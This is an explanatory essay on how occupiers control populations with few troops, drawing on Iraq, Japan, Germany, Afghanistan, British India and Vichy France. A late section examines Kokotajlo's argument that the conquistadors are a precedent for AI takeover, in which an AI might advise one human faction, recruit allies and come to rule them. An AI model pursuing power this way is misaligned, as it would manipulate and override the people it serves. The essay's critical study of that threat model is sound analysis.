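At the same time, Sunni groups that had fought the Americans began changing sides. The movement started in 2006 in Anbar province, where tribal leaders had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, the most violent of the insurgent groups. The Americans paid local men, whom they later called the Sons of Iraq, about $300 a month to guard their own districts. By 2008 there were around 100,000 of them, more than three times the number of American reinforcements. The recruits already knew who belonged to al-Qaeda. Many had recently been insurgents, so recruiting them could also reduce the number of enemy fighters.

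They were also cheap. At $300 a month each, 100,000 men cost $30 million a month, while the Pentagon was spending about $10.3 billion a month on Iraq in the 2007 budget year.

American military deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and Iraqi civilian deaths fell by roughly two thirds over the same months. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tried to find out why violence had fallen. They combined military records of violent incidents in small areas with 70 interviews of coalition officers who had served there. Friedman had also done the study of 171 campaigns in which troop density made little difference.

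"Testing the Surge" compared 38 areas and found that in 24 of them violence fell faster after local men joined the Sons of Iraq, which suggests that the reinforcements alone did not cause the decline. The Sunni change of sides probably wasn't enough by itself either. Several tribes had turned on al-Qaeda between 2004 and 2006, but those attempts failed because the Americans did not protect them well enough, and al-Qaeda killed or intimidated their leaders. The paper found little support for the theory that violence fell because militias had finished driving Sunnis and Shias out of each other's neighbourhoods.

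They concluded that violence could not have fallen so quickly and so widely without both the surge and the Sons of Iraq. This is the most careful test available, but it has limits. The pattern was absent in 14 of the 38 areas, nobody assigned troops or recruits at random, and the interviewed officers had reason to think well of their own work. The Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr also ordered his militia to stop fighting in August 2007. The authors thought that the surge and the Sunni realignment had helped push him to do so, but the effect of his order is hard to separate from theirs.

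The gains depended on the Iraqi government keeping the Sons of Iraq on its side. The government distrusted them, found permanent jobs for only some and arrested several of their leaders. American troops left in December 2011. In June 2014 Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul from soldiers and police who greatly outnumbered its fighters on paper.

### Deaths and money

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that violence had killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion, most of them civilians. A household survey in 2013 estimated that the war had caused about 460,000 deaths by 2011, a figure that also includes people who died when hospitals, clean water and transport failed. About 4,500 American service members died.

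The same project estimated that the United States had spent $1.79 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria by 2023, and that the total would reach $2.89 trillion by 2050 as the government pays for veterans' care. In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, had suggested an upper limit of 1 to 2 percent of national income, which a reporter converted to $100–200 billion. The administration was reportedly annoyed that his estimate was so high.

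### Whether more troops would have changed the outcome

People who think more troops would have helped usually focus on the first few months. A larger force could have protected more ministries, guarded more depots and watched the main roads from Syria before the insurgency had money or organisation. Robert Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, told the Senate in 2006 that there had been "clearly insufficient troops" to establish control after the invasion. In the seven earlier cases in *America's Role in Nation-Building*, American forces suffered or inflicted significant casualties only where they were few relative to the population. But small numbers did not always lead to violence, since Japan was peaceful with about five soldiers per 1,000 people.

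The American Interest's article makes a detailed case for the other side, citing analysts who interviewed former Iraqi leaders, read tens of thousands of documents and found no national plan for a guerrilla war. It argues that there were mostly no insurgents yet for extra combat troops to kill. But this also helps the case for more troops, because if the insurgency grew out of the disorder, soldiers who prevented the disorder might have prevented much of the insurgency without having to find any insurgents.

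Its argument about supply is harder to answer. The Army had 170,000 active soldiers in combat units, who were supposed to deploy for one year in three, and 170,000 in the National Guard, who were supposed to deploy for one year in six. That gives 170,000 ÷ 3 + 170,000 ÷ 6 = 85,000 combat soldiers abroad at any time. The Army could exceed this by keeping soldiers abroad longer, as it did, but that wore them out. The United States had been able to send 550,000 troops to the Gulf for the 1991 war because they stayed for only seven months.

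It could therefore probably have kept 300,000 troops in Iraq for half a year, but not for five years. Whether six months of better order would have lasted depends on what Iraqis did next. Thomas Blanton, who directs the archive that obtained the Desert Crossing papers, told CBS News (*War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*) that the game suggested a failed state even with 400,000 troops. He may be right, but the participants discussed political rivalries and did not test forces of different sizes. Iraq also lacked what the political scientist David Edelstein considers one of the main conditions for a successful occupation, an outside enemy against whom the population wants the occupier's protection.

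A larger force in 2003 would probably have saved lives and kept many weapons from the insurgents. It would have been less likely to settle who governed Iraq, or to persuade Sunnis who had lost power to accept the new state. The Americans would still have needed Iraqi allies before the extra troops went home, and Bremer's orders drove away many of the most likely candidates. Four years later, the United States was paying some of them as members of the Sons of Iraq.

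## When military occupations succeed

Most military occupations fail, as Iraq's did. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) assessed 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found seven successes, four mixed results and 13 failures. In a 2008 book of the same title, Edelstein extended the list to 26 cases and still counted seven successes.

He counts a case as an occupation only if the occupier claims no lasting sovereignty over the territory and intends from the start to hand it back. This excludes French Algeria and other colonies, as well as German rule in wartime France, since Germany planned to keep control.

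Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if it achieves enough to justify the money spent, the lives lost and the opportunities given up, and if the gains last well after the troops leave. Keeping the territory quiet is not enough. He calls the American occupation of the Philippines a failure because it was long and costly and antagonised Japan, although the army beat the insurgents and McGrath counted the campaign as a success.

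Occupiers with modest aims succeeded less often than ambitious ones. In seven of the 24 cases, the occupier wanted only to stop the territory from becoming a threat, and two succeeded at least partly. In the other 17, the occupier also tried to build a political system and an economy, and nine succeeded at least partly. The ambitious group includes West Germany and Japan, so the difference may have little to do with ambition.

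### Why occupiers run out of time

Edelstein's central argument is that turning an enemy into a stable and friendly country takes years, but the longer foreign troops stay, the more the population resents them and the more the public at home wants them back. An occupier that is failing can leave early and risk having to return, or stay and spend more for smaller gains. The United States left Cuba in 1902 after four years and had to reoccupy it in 1906. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and, by one count, declared nearly 120 times in the next 25 years that it meant to leave, but it stayed until 1954.

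When the occupier and the population fear the same foreign enemy, the population is more willing to tolerate the occupation in exchange for protection, and the occupier has its own reasons to continue it. Britain's occupation of Egypt lacked such a shared enemy, because the British worried about France gaining control of the Suez Canal, whereas the Egyptians wanted to be rid of all European occupiers. A threat from inside the country usually makes an occupation harder, because even if some groups value the occupier's protection, others see the occupation as an obstacle to their own goals.

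Edelstein adds that people accept an occupation more readily if they need help to rebuild after a war and if they believe the occupier's promise to leave. Announcing a departure date is a poor way to convince them, because opponents can wait until then. He prefers a gradual handover that depends on cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, returning the south to Italian administration while still fighting further north.

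| Condition | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outside threat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared outside threat | 17 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Population needed help | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Partly needed help | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not need help | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Promise to leave highly credible | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat credible | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

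### Japan

When Japan surrendered in August 1945, it had around four million armed soldiers in the home islands. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, thought he might need from 200,000 to 600,000 troops for the first six months. Dobbins and colleagues put the American force at 354,675 at the end of the year, or about five for every 1,000 Japanese. Edelstein gives an initial figure of 450,000, or about six for every 1,000. No American soldier died in combat after the surrender.

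The Americans needed so few troops mainly because the Japanese state kept working and followed their orders. The emperor ordered his forces to surrender, and members of his family travelled abroad to make sure distant armies obeyed. The Japanese army and navy ministries then demobilised their own men, finishing in the home islands by mid-October. American patrols looked for hidden weapons and watched the Japanese dump ammunition into the sea.

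MacArthur's civilian headquarters sent written orders to the Japanese ministries, which worked out the details. The headquarters employed about 3,500 people at its peak in 1948, or about one for every 20,000 Japanese, and only about a quarter of them worked on the reforms. Washington had chosen to govern through the ministries to save troops and money, and the Americans had too few people who knew Japanese.

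This arrangement required political compromises. In a June 1945 poll, 77 percent of Americans wanted the emperor severely punished, but MacArthur kept him on the throne and protected him from prosecution. The occupiers banned about 210,000 people from public life, four fifths of them military officers. Only 1,809 were bureaucrats, because bureaucrats were carrying out the purge.

Japan was also exhausted. Bombing had left nearly nine million people homeless, the food distribution system had collapsed, and the 1945 rice harvest was about 40 percent below normal. MacArthur told Washington that it would have to send either more food or more soldiers, and it sent food. Japan still paid for much of its own occupation. By Edelstein's account, it spent twice as much on the occupation as it received in American aid.

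The Soviet threat came too late to explain why Japan was quiet for the first two years of the occupation. American officials began to treat Japan as a future ally against the Soviet Union around 1947, when the main political reforms were already in place. Many Japanese on the left had welcomed the Americans as liberators and grew disillusioned after the policy changed. The threat did help later. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru disliked some of the American reforms but was grateful to MacArthur for keeping Soviet troops out of the northern island of Hokkaido. Stalin had probably given up on Japan by then, so an occupier may benefit even from a threat that is mostly imagined.

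### West Germany

The Americans had no working government to give orders to in Germany. Gott (2005), in *Mobility, Vigilance, and Justice*, describes a country with no officials in charge, no police to keep order, and thousands of refugees looking for food. The Allies had also expected Nazi fanatics to fight on as guerrillas. American soldiers could be fined $65, about a month's pay for a private overseas, just for shaking a German's hand. The guerrillas never appeared in large numbers.

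At first the Americans had so many soldiers that they guarded practically everything of value. But the force shrank from nearly three million to 90,000 in the first two years, according to the Marshall Foundation (2026). More than 16 million Germans lived in the American zone, so 90,000 troops came to fewer than six per 1,000 inhabitants, not far from the ratio in Japan. Edelstein gives a representative figure of 400,000 for the American, British and French forces together.

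Teams of 8 to 15 officers supervised the German administration as it revived. The purge reached 2.5 percent of the population, compared with 0.29 percent in Japan, but the Americans had abandoned it by 1949 because they wanted West Germany rebuilt quickly. Dobbins and colleagues calculate that Germany received $11.6 billion in outside aid in the first two years, at 2001 prices, or a little over $200 per person. Japan received $4.1 billion, or less than $60 per person.

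West Germans had a more immediate reason than the Japanese to fear the Soviet Union, whose army held eastern Germany. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949, recalled that in Berlin, where the Soviets were closest, "we could do no wrong", while Germans further west were more inclined to criticise. The Americans let the West Germans form a federal government in 1949, three years before the occupation formally ended, and this made the American promise to leave easier to believe.

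### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in late 2001 with very few American ground troops. In 2003 there were about 14,000 American and international soldiers in a country of more than 20 million people, or roughly 0.6 per 1,000. Dobbins and colleagues calculated that Kosovo had received 50 times as many troops per person as Afghanistan and 25 times as much money.

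The Taliban regrouped, largely in Pakistan, and by the late 2000s they controlled or threatened much of the Afghan countryside. President Barack Obama raised the American force to about 100,000. The United States and its allies had around 130,000 troops in Afghanistan in 2011, or 4.5 per 1,000 Afghans, nearly the density that had been enough in Japan. About 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police brought the total to about 15 per 1,000, more than McGrath recommended.

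But Afghanistan's new government depended on foreign money, many Afghans considered it corrupt, and it had an armed rival with a refuge across the border. When Obama announced the reinforcements, he also said that withdrawals would begin in July 2011. Edelstein's objection to deadlines applies here, although the Taliban might well have waited for foreign troops to leave even without one.

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its forces by May 2021, and President Joe Biden later moved the date to September. The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on 15 August. The Afghan government listed about 300,000 soldiers and police, but some did not exist, many had gone unpaid, and the air force could not keep flying without foreign mechanics. Whole units surrendered after local negotiations. The American inspector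 general for Afghan reconstruction judged that the decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the single most important cause of the collapse.

When Edelstein assessed conditions in Afghanistan in 2004, he found an internal threat and a population that only partly wanted help, so his theory predicted failure. Dobbins and colleagues would point to the lack of money and troops in the early years. Both explanations fit. A larger force in 2002 might have given the new government time to establish itself before the Taliban returned, but it could not have given Afghans and Americans a common foreign enemy.

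### Taking wealth from a conquered country

Edelstein counts an occupation as a success only if the occupier leaves a harmless or friendly country behind. A conqueror that only wants goods can succeed without meeting that standard. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied German rule over Belgium and northern France in the First World War and over nearly all of Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit modern industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

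Liberman argued that economic development gives a conqueror more leverage, because people in an industrial economy need wages, coal and rationed food and so have strong reasons to keep working under whoever controls the supply. Many writers had expected the education and nationalism that also come with development to make a population harder to rule. Liberman thought a conquered industrial country would be worth at least half as much to a war effort as a committed ally of the same size.

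Germany took an enormous amount from occupied Western Europe. It initially charged France 400 million francs a day for occupation costs, far more than its troops there cost. These payments equaled more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and around half in 1943. French officials did most of the collecting, which kept the German staff small.

The figures overstate the profit because they leave out what Germany spent on conquering France and then defending its coast. Some of the wealth came from running down stocks and machinery and leaving people hungry, which could not have gone on for decades. Farmers and firms also hid part of their production and sold it on the black market. In the Ruhr, miners and railwaymen stopped work when French and Belgian troops arrived in 1923, and for months the occupiers got little coal. Liberman could reply that his conclusion is about what brutal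 rulers can do, and that France and Belgium were less ruthless than Nazi Germany. His conclusion probably holds best for mines and factories, where an overseer can see whether people are working.

A ruler can also profit from a territory and still lose it. France held the Saar, a German coal region, from 1920 to 1935 with about 7,000 troops and profited from its mines. The inhabitants then voted to rejoin Germany, which Hitler already ruled.

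Russia is trying to absorb the provinces of south-eastern Ukraine permanently and erase Ukrainian identity there, according to a book review in Inside Story, so the case falls outside Edelstein's definition. Lewis (2025) reports in *Occupation* that more than half of the pre-war population fled and that most of those who stayed were hostile, but Russia still found local politicians to front its administration. Phipps (2025), in *How Russia imposed its control over a hostile population*, quotes Lewis on how Russian forces and their proxies kidnapped, tortured and killed civilians and officials and seized Ukrainian businesses.

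The flight of so many opponents must have made the territory easier to control, though Russia also lost workers and taxpayers. It is hard to say how many soldiers the occupation itself required, because Russia had several hundred thousand in the region to fight the Ukrainian army. The evidence is also limited because, as Bowie points out in *Collaboration and oppression*, Lewis could not visit the occupied areas and relied on documents, social media and interviews with exiles, who are likely to be more hostile to Russia than those who stayed.

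### Whether occupiers can impose democracy

An occupier might need fewer troops if people willingly obey the government it installs. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) tested whether overthrowing a foreign government leads to democracy, using 70 cases from the twentieth century. On average, the countries became little more democratic than similar ones that outsiders had left alone. Holding elections and building new institutions helped only in countries that were already rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government.

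West Germany and Japan had those advantages, but countries whose governments are easiest to overthrow usually lack them, which Downes and Monten call a paradox in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. They found that results were worst where outsiders replaced the leader but left the rest of the regime in place, as the United States did in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

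Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, doubts that the list of cases is complete. The list omits foreign missions that helped to end civil wars, as in Bosnia, and countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pressed an allied government to liberalise without removing its leader. Some of these countries became more democratic. Peceny also notes that efforts to build institutions had a positive effect in the data, though it was only weakly significant once Monten and Downes compared similar countries. He accepts that adding the missing cases, including failures, might not change the overall finding.

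Installing a new ruler can also create work for soldiers. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) covers two centuries of regime changes and finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. More than 40 percent of the countries had a civil war within ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay on the history site Bunk. Outsiders often intervene in countries that are already unstable, so the interventions did not cause all of these wars.

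### Threat or a working state

Edelstein's results on outside threats are weaker evidence than they look, because six of his seven successes began between 1943 and 1945. All six came out of the Second World War, and the United States or the Soviet Union ran or helped to run each of them, so they are closer to one or two independent tests of the theory than to six. Edelstein considered the numbers too small for a standard significance test.

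Some of the scores are also debatable. After 1945 the Soviet Union wanted to keep Austria out of the Western bloc, while the Western powers wanted it to join. Austria became neutral in 1955. Edelstein scored the Soviet occupation of the east as a failure and the Western occupation of the rest as a success. This is defensible because Austrians rejected communism and built a liberal democracy, but neutrality gave the Soviets one of their main aims. If the Western occupation were scored as mixed, five of the seven occupations with a shared threat would still be successes, compared with one of the other 17.

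A rival explanation is that Germany, Japan, Italy and Austria already had industry, trained officials and a habit of obeying them. The occupation of the German Rhineland after the First World War helps to separate the two explanations. About 150,000 troops occupied part of the same country, whose population was tired of war, but there was no common enemy. The Americans there expected hatred and found almost none. Yet the Allies quarrelled over their aims, the last of them left in 1930, and Germany became a threat again within a few years. North Korea was poor and had just emerged from 35 years of Japanese rule, but Edelstein counts the Soviet occupation there as a success because the country stayed in the communist bloc.

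These two cases suggest that a shared threat matters more for whose side a country takes after an occupation, while a working administration and a war-weary population matter more for keeping it quiet during the occupation. The order of events in Japan suggests the same. Causation may also run in the other direction, as Edelstein acknowledges, because people who are content with an occupier are more likely to see its enemies as their own.

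His theory has done reasonably well on cases that were still open in 2004. It correctly predicted failure in Afghanistan, but its predictions for Bosnia and Kosovo were too pessimistic, since neither has gone back to war. But foreign troops were still in both 25 years after they arrived, so neither is a clear success by his standard.

### What can replace soldiers

Large troop numbers have not made up for missing political conditions. The Soviet Union had 200,000 soldiers in eastern Austria, at least twice as many as the Western powers had in the rest of the country, but could not persuade Austrians to vote for communists. Vietnam had 180,000 soldiers in Cambodia after 1979, or roughly 25 for every 1,000 inhabitants, but Edelstein counts that occupation as a failure.

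In these cases, the best substitute for soldiers is an administration that people already obey and whose leaders order everyone to cooperate. It supplies police, clerks and tax collectors who know the country, and it can disarm its own army. Defeating the enemy completely also reduces the number of troops needed, because no armed rival remains. After Germany's complete defeat, the occupation succeeded even though the government had collapsed, but the Americans started with far more soldiers there. Supplying food can also replace some troops when people are hungry enough to riot.

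Generous aid and democratic reform are less clearly substitutes for manpower. Japan received less aid per person than Haiti in the 1990s, and about as much as Afghanistan after 2001. Japan held its first free elections in April 1946, when it had already been quiet for seven months. The elections may have helped keep the country quiet, but they cannot explain why it was quiet before they were held.

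A shared threat mostly gives an occupier more time, but it can eventually also reduce the number of soldiers it needs if the occupied country is willing to arm against the same enemy. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, the United States moved all but one of its divisions in Japan to Korea. The Japanese government reluctantly created a National Police Reserve of up to 75,000 men to take their place, and the occupation continued for almost two more years.

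## How small groups have ruled through local collaborators

Few conquerors have inherited a government as obedient as Japan's was in 1945. Those who wanted to rule with few of their own people usually had to build a similar one by recruiting soldiers, police, clerks and tax collectors from the conquered population. Historians call it indirect rule when the conqueror leaves local princes or chiefs in office and governs through them.

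### How the arrangement works

A conqueror with few soldiers needs a divided society in which to find allies. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the city-state of Tlaxcala had been resisting the Aztec empire for decades. Its army fought the Spaniards and then joined them. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo credits the Tlaxcalans with providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532, just as one Inca prince was defeating his brother in a civil war, and later found allies on the losing side.

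The conqueror then keeps the existing elites in office, or replaces them with rivals who owe him their positions. A local lord already knows who should pay tax and who might be hiding a rebel, and people are used to obeying him. Few Spaniards spoke the languages of Mexico at first, so the Spanish left most local lords in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

Collaborators expect a reward. In a chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall describe a lord named Matzatzin, who received a lance, a sword and a captain's title from Cortés and then conquered as many as twenty towns in southern Mexico before the Aztec capital fell. The story comes from his grandson, who was asking for an exemption from tribute in return for Matzatzin's service, though some thirty witnesses supported his account.

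Collaborators who have already served also have a reason to stay loyal, because their neighbours may take revenge once the foreigners leave, as happened in Algeria to the harkis, Algerians who had fought for France. Rulers also deter defection by punishing mutiny. They can recruit from groups that distrust one another, so that if one group revolts, the others won't help it.

A conqueror who rules through local collaborators still needs some soldiers of his own for when this arrangement fails. Suppose each of ten provinces would take 5,000 soldiers to recapture. A reserve of 10,000 could deal with two revolts at once, and is far smaller than the force needed to guard all ten provinces permanently. But it would be too small if three provinces rebelled together.

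### British India

The Indian Civil Service, the senior administration of British India, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. They administered nearly 300 million people, according to Times Higher Education's *Dances with wolves, rains and red tape*, or about one official for every 250,000 people. Most of these officials became district officers. LSU Libraries' *Running Your Little Empire* describes a district officer as a virtual ruler, helped by Indian officials and clerks and perhaps a few other Europeans.

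The British population as a whole was also small. Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* counts 168,000 Britons in India in 1931, of whom 60,000 were in the army and police and 4,000 in civil government. The soldiers and police amounted to 0.2 per 1,000 inhabitants, a fifth of the minimum in Quinlivan's lowest band. They were too few to keep order by themselves, even if everyone in the country had been content.

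The East India Company, a British trading company that ruled most of India until 1858, relied mainly on Indian soldiers. It first recruited local troops to guard its warehouses, then used them to conquer its neighbours. World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny* reports that the Company's nineteenth-century armies had about seven Indian soldiers for each British one. Many joined because the Company paid better than other employers. In 1857 it had around 45,000 British and more than 230,000 Indian soldiers, or about 1.4 soldiers per 1,000 people in a population of perhaps 200 million. Indian princes governed about a third of the subcontinent and kept order there with their own men.

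### The mutiny of 1857

The Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three armies, had 135,000 Indian soldiers and 24,000 Europeans, according to the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* If about 18% of the Indian soldiers had changed sides, they would have equalled the army's Europeans in number.

On 10 May 1857, soldiers at Meerut freed 85 comrades imprisoned for refusing to use new rifle cartridges. The cartridges were rumoured to be greased with cow and pig fat, which offended both Hindus and Muslims. The mutineers took Delhi the next day. The mutiny eventually affected all ten of the Bengal Army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 infantry regiments. Dispossessed princes and thousands of peasants joined in. By the museum's lower count, there were only 35,000 British soldiers in all of India, and reinforcements took months to arrive.

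The British survived because most of their other collaborators stayed loyal. Few soldiers in the Company's Madras and Bombay armies mutinied. Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas fought for the British, partly because they feared the return of the Mughals, the dynasty that had dominated India before the British. More than half of the force that stormed Delhi that September came from India and Nepal. The rebels also disagreed about whom to restore to power, and many mutineers simply went home.

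Historians dispute whether better management could have prevented the revolt. David (2001), in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, argues that the soldiers revolted mainly over their working conditions and used religion partly as a cover for those grievances. He quotes the older view of the Indian historian S. N. Sen, who thought a mutiny was "inherent in the constitution of the empire" because the soldiers were holding down their own country for foreigners. The Madras and Bombay armies served the same foreigners and stayed loyal, which supports David. But Sen could reply that an empire that depends on several armies can face a revolt if it mismanages just one of them.

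Punishment did not reliably deter defection either. After a few men in one regiment defied their officers in March 1857, the British disbanded the whole regiment. Many soldiers elsewhere thought this unfair, and it may have pushed some of them to revolt.

After the 1857 rebellion, an official commission recommended one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers in Bengal, and one for every three in Madras and Bombay. Keeping 230,000 Indian soldiers at the Bengal ratio would have required 115,000 British soldiers, more than twice as many as before the rebellion. Britain instead sent more of its own troops, cut the number of Indian soldiers, and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands.

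### Police in occupied France and Denmark

Germany relied on collaborators in western Europe during the Second World War. The historians Michael Marrus and Robert Paxton, in *Vichy France and the Jews* (1981), put the German police in occupied France at no more than about 3,000 in mid-1942. France had roughly 100,000 police of its own. For every 1,000 inhabitants, there were 2.5 French police and fewer than 0.1 German police. The French figure is close to the level of ordinary American policing. The German army was also in France, but mainly to defend the coast and deter revolts.

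On 16 and 17 July 1942, French police in Paris arrested nearly 13,000 Jews, whom the Germans then deported to be murdered. The police found them using a card index that French officials had compiled from a census. A few thousand Germans who did not know the city could hardly have done the same. But the police caught fewer than half of the more than 27,000 people whose names they had, partly because some policemen warned families in advance.

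French officials complied with the Germans for several reasons besides fear. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy wanted to preserve its authority. Its police chief, René Bousquet, agreed that French police would arrest foreign Jews, and in exchange the Germans left those police under French command. Marc Olivier Baruch's study of the civil service, *Servir l'État français* (1997), emphasises officials' habits, concern for their careers, and belief that they should obey any government that seemed legal. Many officials also told themselves that things would be worse if they resigned. In 1941 only one judge in France, Paul Didier, refused to swear loyalty to Pétain.

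In *Heroes and Villains* (2023), Julia Cagé and colleagues measured how Pétain's prestige affected collaboration with the Nazis. During the First World War, French regiments rotated through the battle of Verdun in a fairly arbitrary order, so only some served under Pétain, who became a national hero there. The home towns of those regiments later produced about 7 percent more Nazi collaborators per inhabitant than other towns. The effect is modest, and the data cover party members and informers as well as officials. Still, the result suggests that a respected local leader can make collaboration easier to justify.

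In Denmark, fewer than a hundred German officials at first supervised a country of 3.8 million people, because the Danish king, parliament and police carried on working. The arrangement broke down in August 1943, when the government resigned rather than accept German demands to suppress strikes and sabotage. That October the Germans tried to arrest Denmark's 7,500 or so Jews without the help of the Danish police, and caught fewer than 500. Most of the others escaped by boat to Sweden. The operation failed partly because the Germans lacked police help, but also because Sweden was close by and some German officials were half-hearted about the arrests. In September 1944 the Germans stopped trusting the Danish police altogether and deported about 2,000 of them.

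### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Some researchers see the sixteenth-century Spanish and Portuguese conquests as a warning about AI. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to take over the world.

He gives three examples. Cortés landed with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, within about two years. Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. All three were far from home, knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with other Europeans.

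Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to somewhat better technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken over Mexico. If he is right, an AI might win with a similarly modest lead, perhaps by advising one group of humans in a conflict and ending up ruling them. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings more allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

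### Who did the fighting

The number of Europeans is a poor guide to the size of these armies. The table uses figures from Oudijk and Restall for Mexico and Guatemala, and from HistoryNet for Peru.

| Force | Spaniards | Indigenous allies | Allies per Spaniard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés near the coast, 1519 | about 400 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Siege of the Aztec capital, 1521 | about 500 | at least 24,000 | at least 48 |
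| Pedro de Alvarado in Guatemala, 1520s | 250 | 5,000–6,000 | 20–24 |
| Defence of Cuzco, 1536 | 196 | about 500 | 2.6 |

Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) puts the Aztec empire's population at about 6 million, or 15,000 for each of the first 400 Spaniards. Yet by 1521, at least 98 percent of the army besieging the capital was Indigenous. Kokotajlo gives the same percentage and thinks it supports his view, because an AI might also recruit most of its force from the people it was conquering.

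Carballo thinks the allies had their own plans. The Aztecs taxed the cities they defeated but mostly let them run their own affairs, and the Tlaxcalans probably expected the Spaniards to do the same. On this reading, the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés to destroy an old enemy, and some of what looks like Spanish cunning was Tlaxcalan strategy. Cortés also needed his allies to survive. After the Spaniards were driven out of the Aztec capital with heavy losses in June 1520, a Tlaxcalan ruler named Maxixcatzin took them in and persuaded his people not to change sides.

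Cuzco is better evidence for Kokotajlo, because 196 Spaniards and about 500 allies held the city against a vast Inca army. But the technological gap there may have been larger than he allows. The military historian John Guilmartin argued in 1991 that horses, steel weapons and disciplined fighting in groups gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage over the Incas in open battle. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards more than once.

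The Spaniards in Peru also had more help than the Cuzco figures suggest. An Inca army besieged Lima in 1536, and the science writer Heather Pringle describes a study of skeletons from near the city that suggests Andean people fought on the Spanish side. The Huanca people of the Xauxa valley supported Pizarro from his arrival. A list by one of their lords, in Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de los indios*, begins with the loss of 596 men and 119 women on one journey. The Huancas wanted rewards for such services, so they had reason to overstate the numbers. Flores Núñez (2020) writes in *La participación indígena durante la revuelta de Francisco Hernández Girón (1553-1554)* that many twentieth-century historians in Peru called such collaboration treason, while newer work describes local elites as trying to survive and keep their position.

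### Disease and ports

Critics of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached the Mexican coast in the spring of 1520, and *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) traces it to the Aztec capital by that autumn. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled the Spaniards, after he had ruled for only eighty days. McCaa thinks the death rate was below one half but well above what smallpox caused in Europe at the time, and he rejects the historian Francis Brooks's argument that the outbreak was mild. A 2021 article on Noticonquista, a Mexican history site, treats the epidemic as only one of several causes of the later population decline.

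Kokotajlo at first cautioned that small forces might win like this only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. He noted that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and argued that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards.

The dates partly support him, because Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, months before smallpox arrived. But the 90 percent argument accounts only for the loss of warriors. Smallpox also killed rulers, and McCaa quotes Cortés telling the Spanish king that local people had asked him to choose replacements. In Peru, an earlier epidemic probably killed the emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease thus created the divisions and vacancies that a small group needs to rule through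 others.

Afonso's campaign shows less about ruling a population. Kokotajlo acknowledges that Afonso wanted strategic ports and did not try to conquer whole empires. A fleet can supply a port and move the same soldiers from one to another, so the Portuguese did not need to control the countryside. They still used local men to help police and garrison the places they took. Afonso also never completed his plan to control the region's trade, because he failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513.

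Kokotajlo denies picking only the successes, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. He mentions perhaps a dozen other expeditions that found little and starved. But small forces did best where millions of people already paid tribute to a capital. The Spaniards did much worse against some peoples with no emperor to capture or central tax system to take over. They needed about twenty years to establish themselves in Yucatán, where the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and they never subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile.

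### The power of the helpers

Ruling through collaborators reduces the number of outsiders a conqueror needs, but locals then have to do the work. Occupied France had about as many police per inhabitant as a peaceful country, and nearly all of them were French. British India seems to have managed with fewer soldiers, but that count excludes the princes' troops, the landlords' men and the village watchmen. Willing local elites may reduce the total somewhat, since people who obey their usual lord need less watching, but it never fell to anywhere near a thousand officials.

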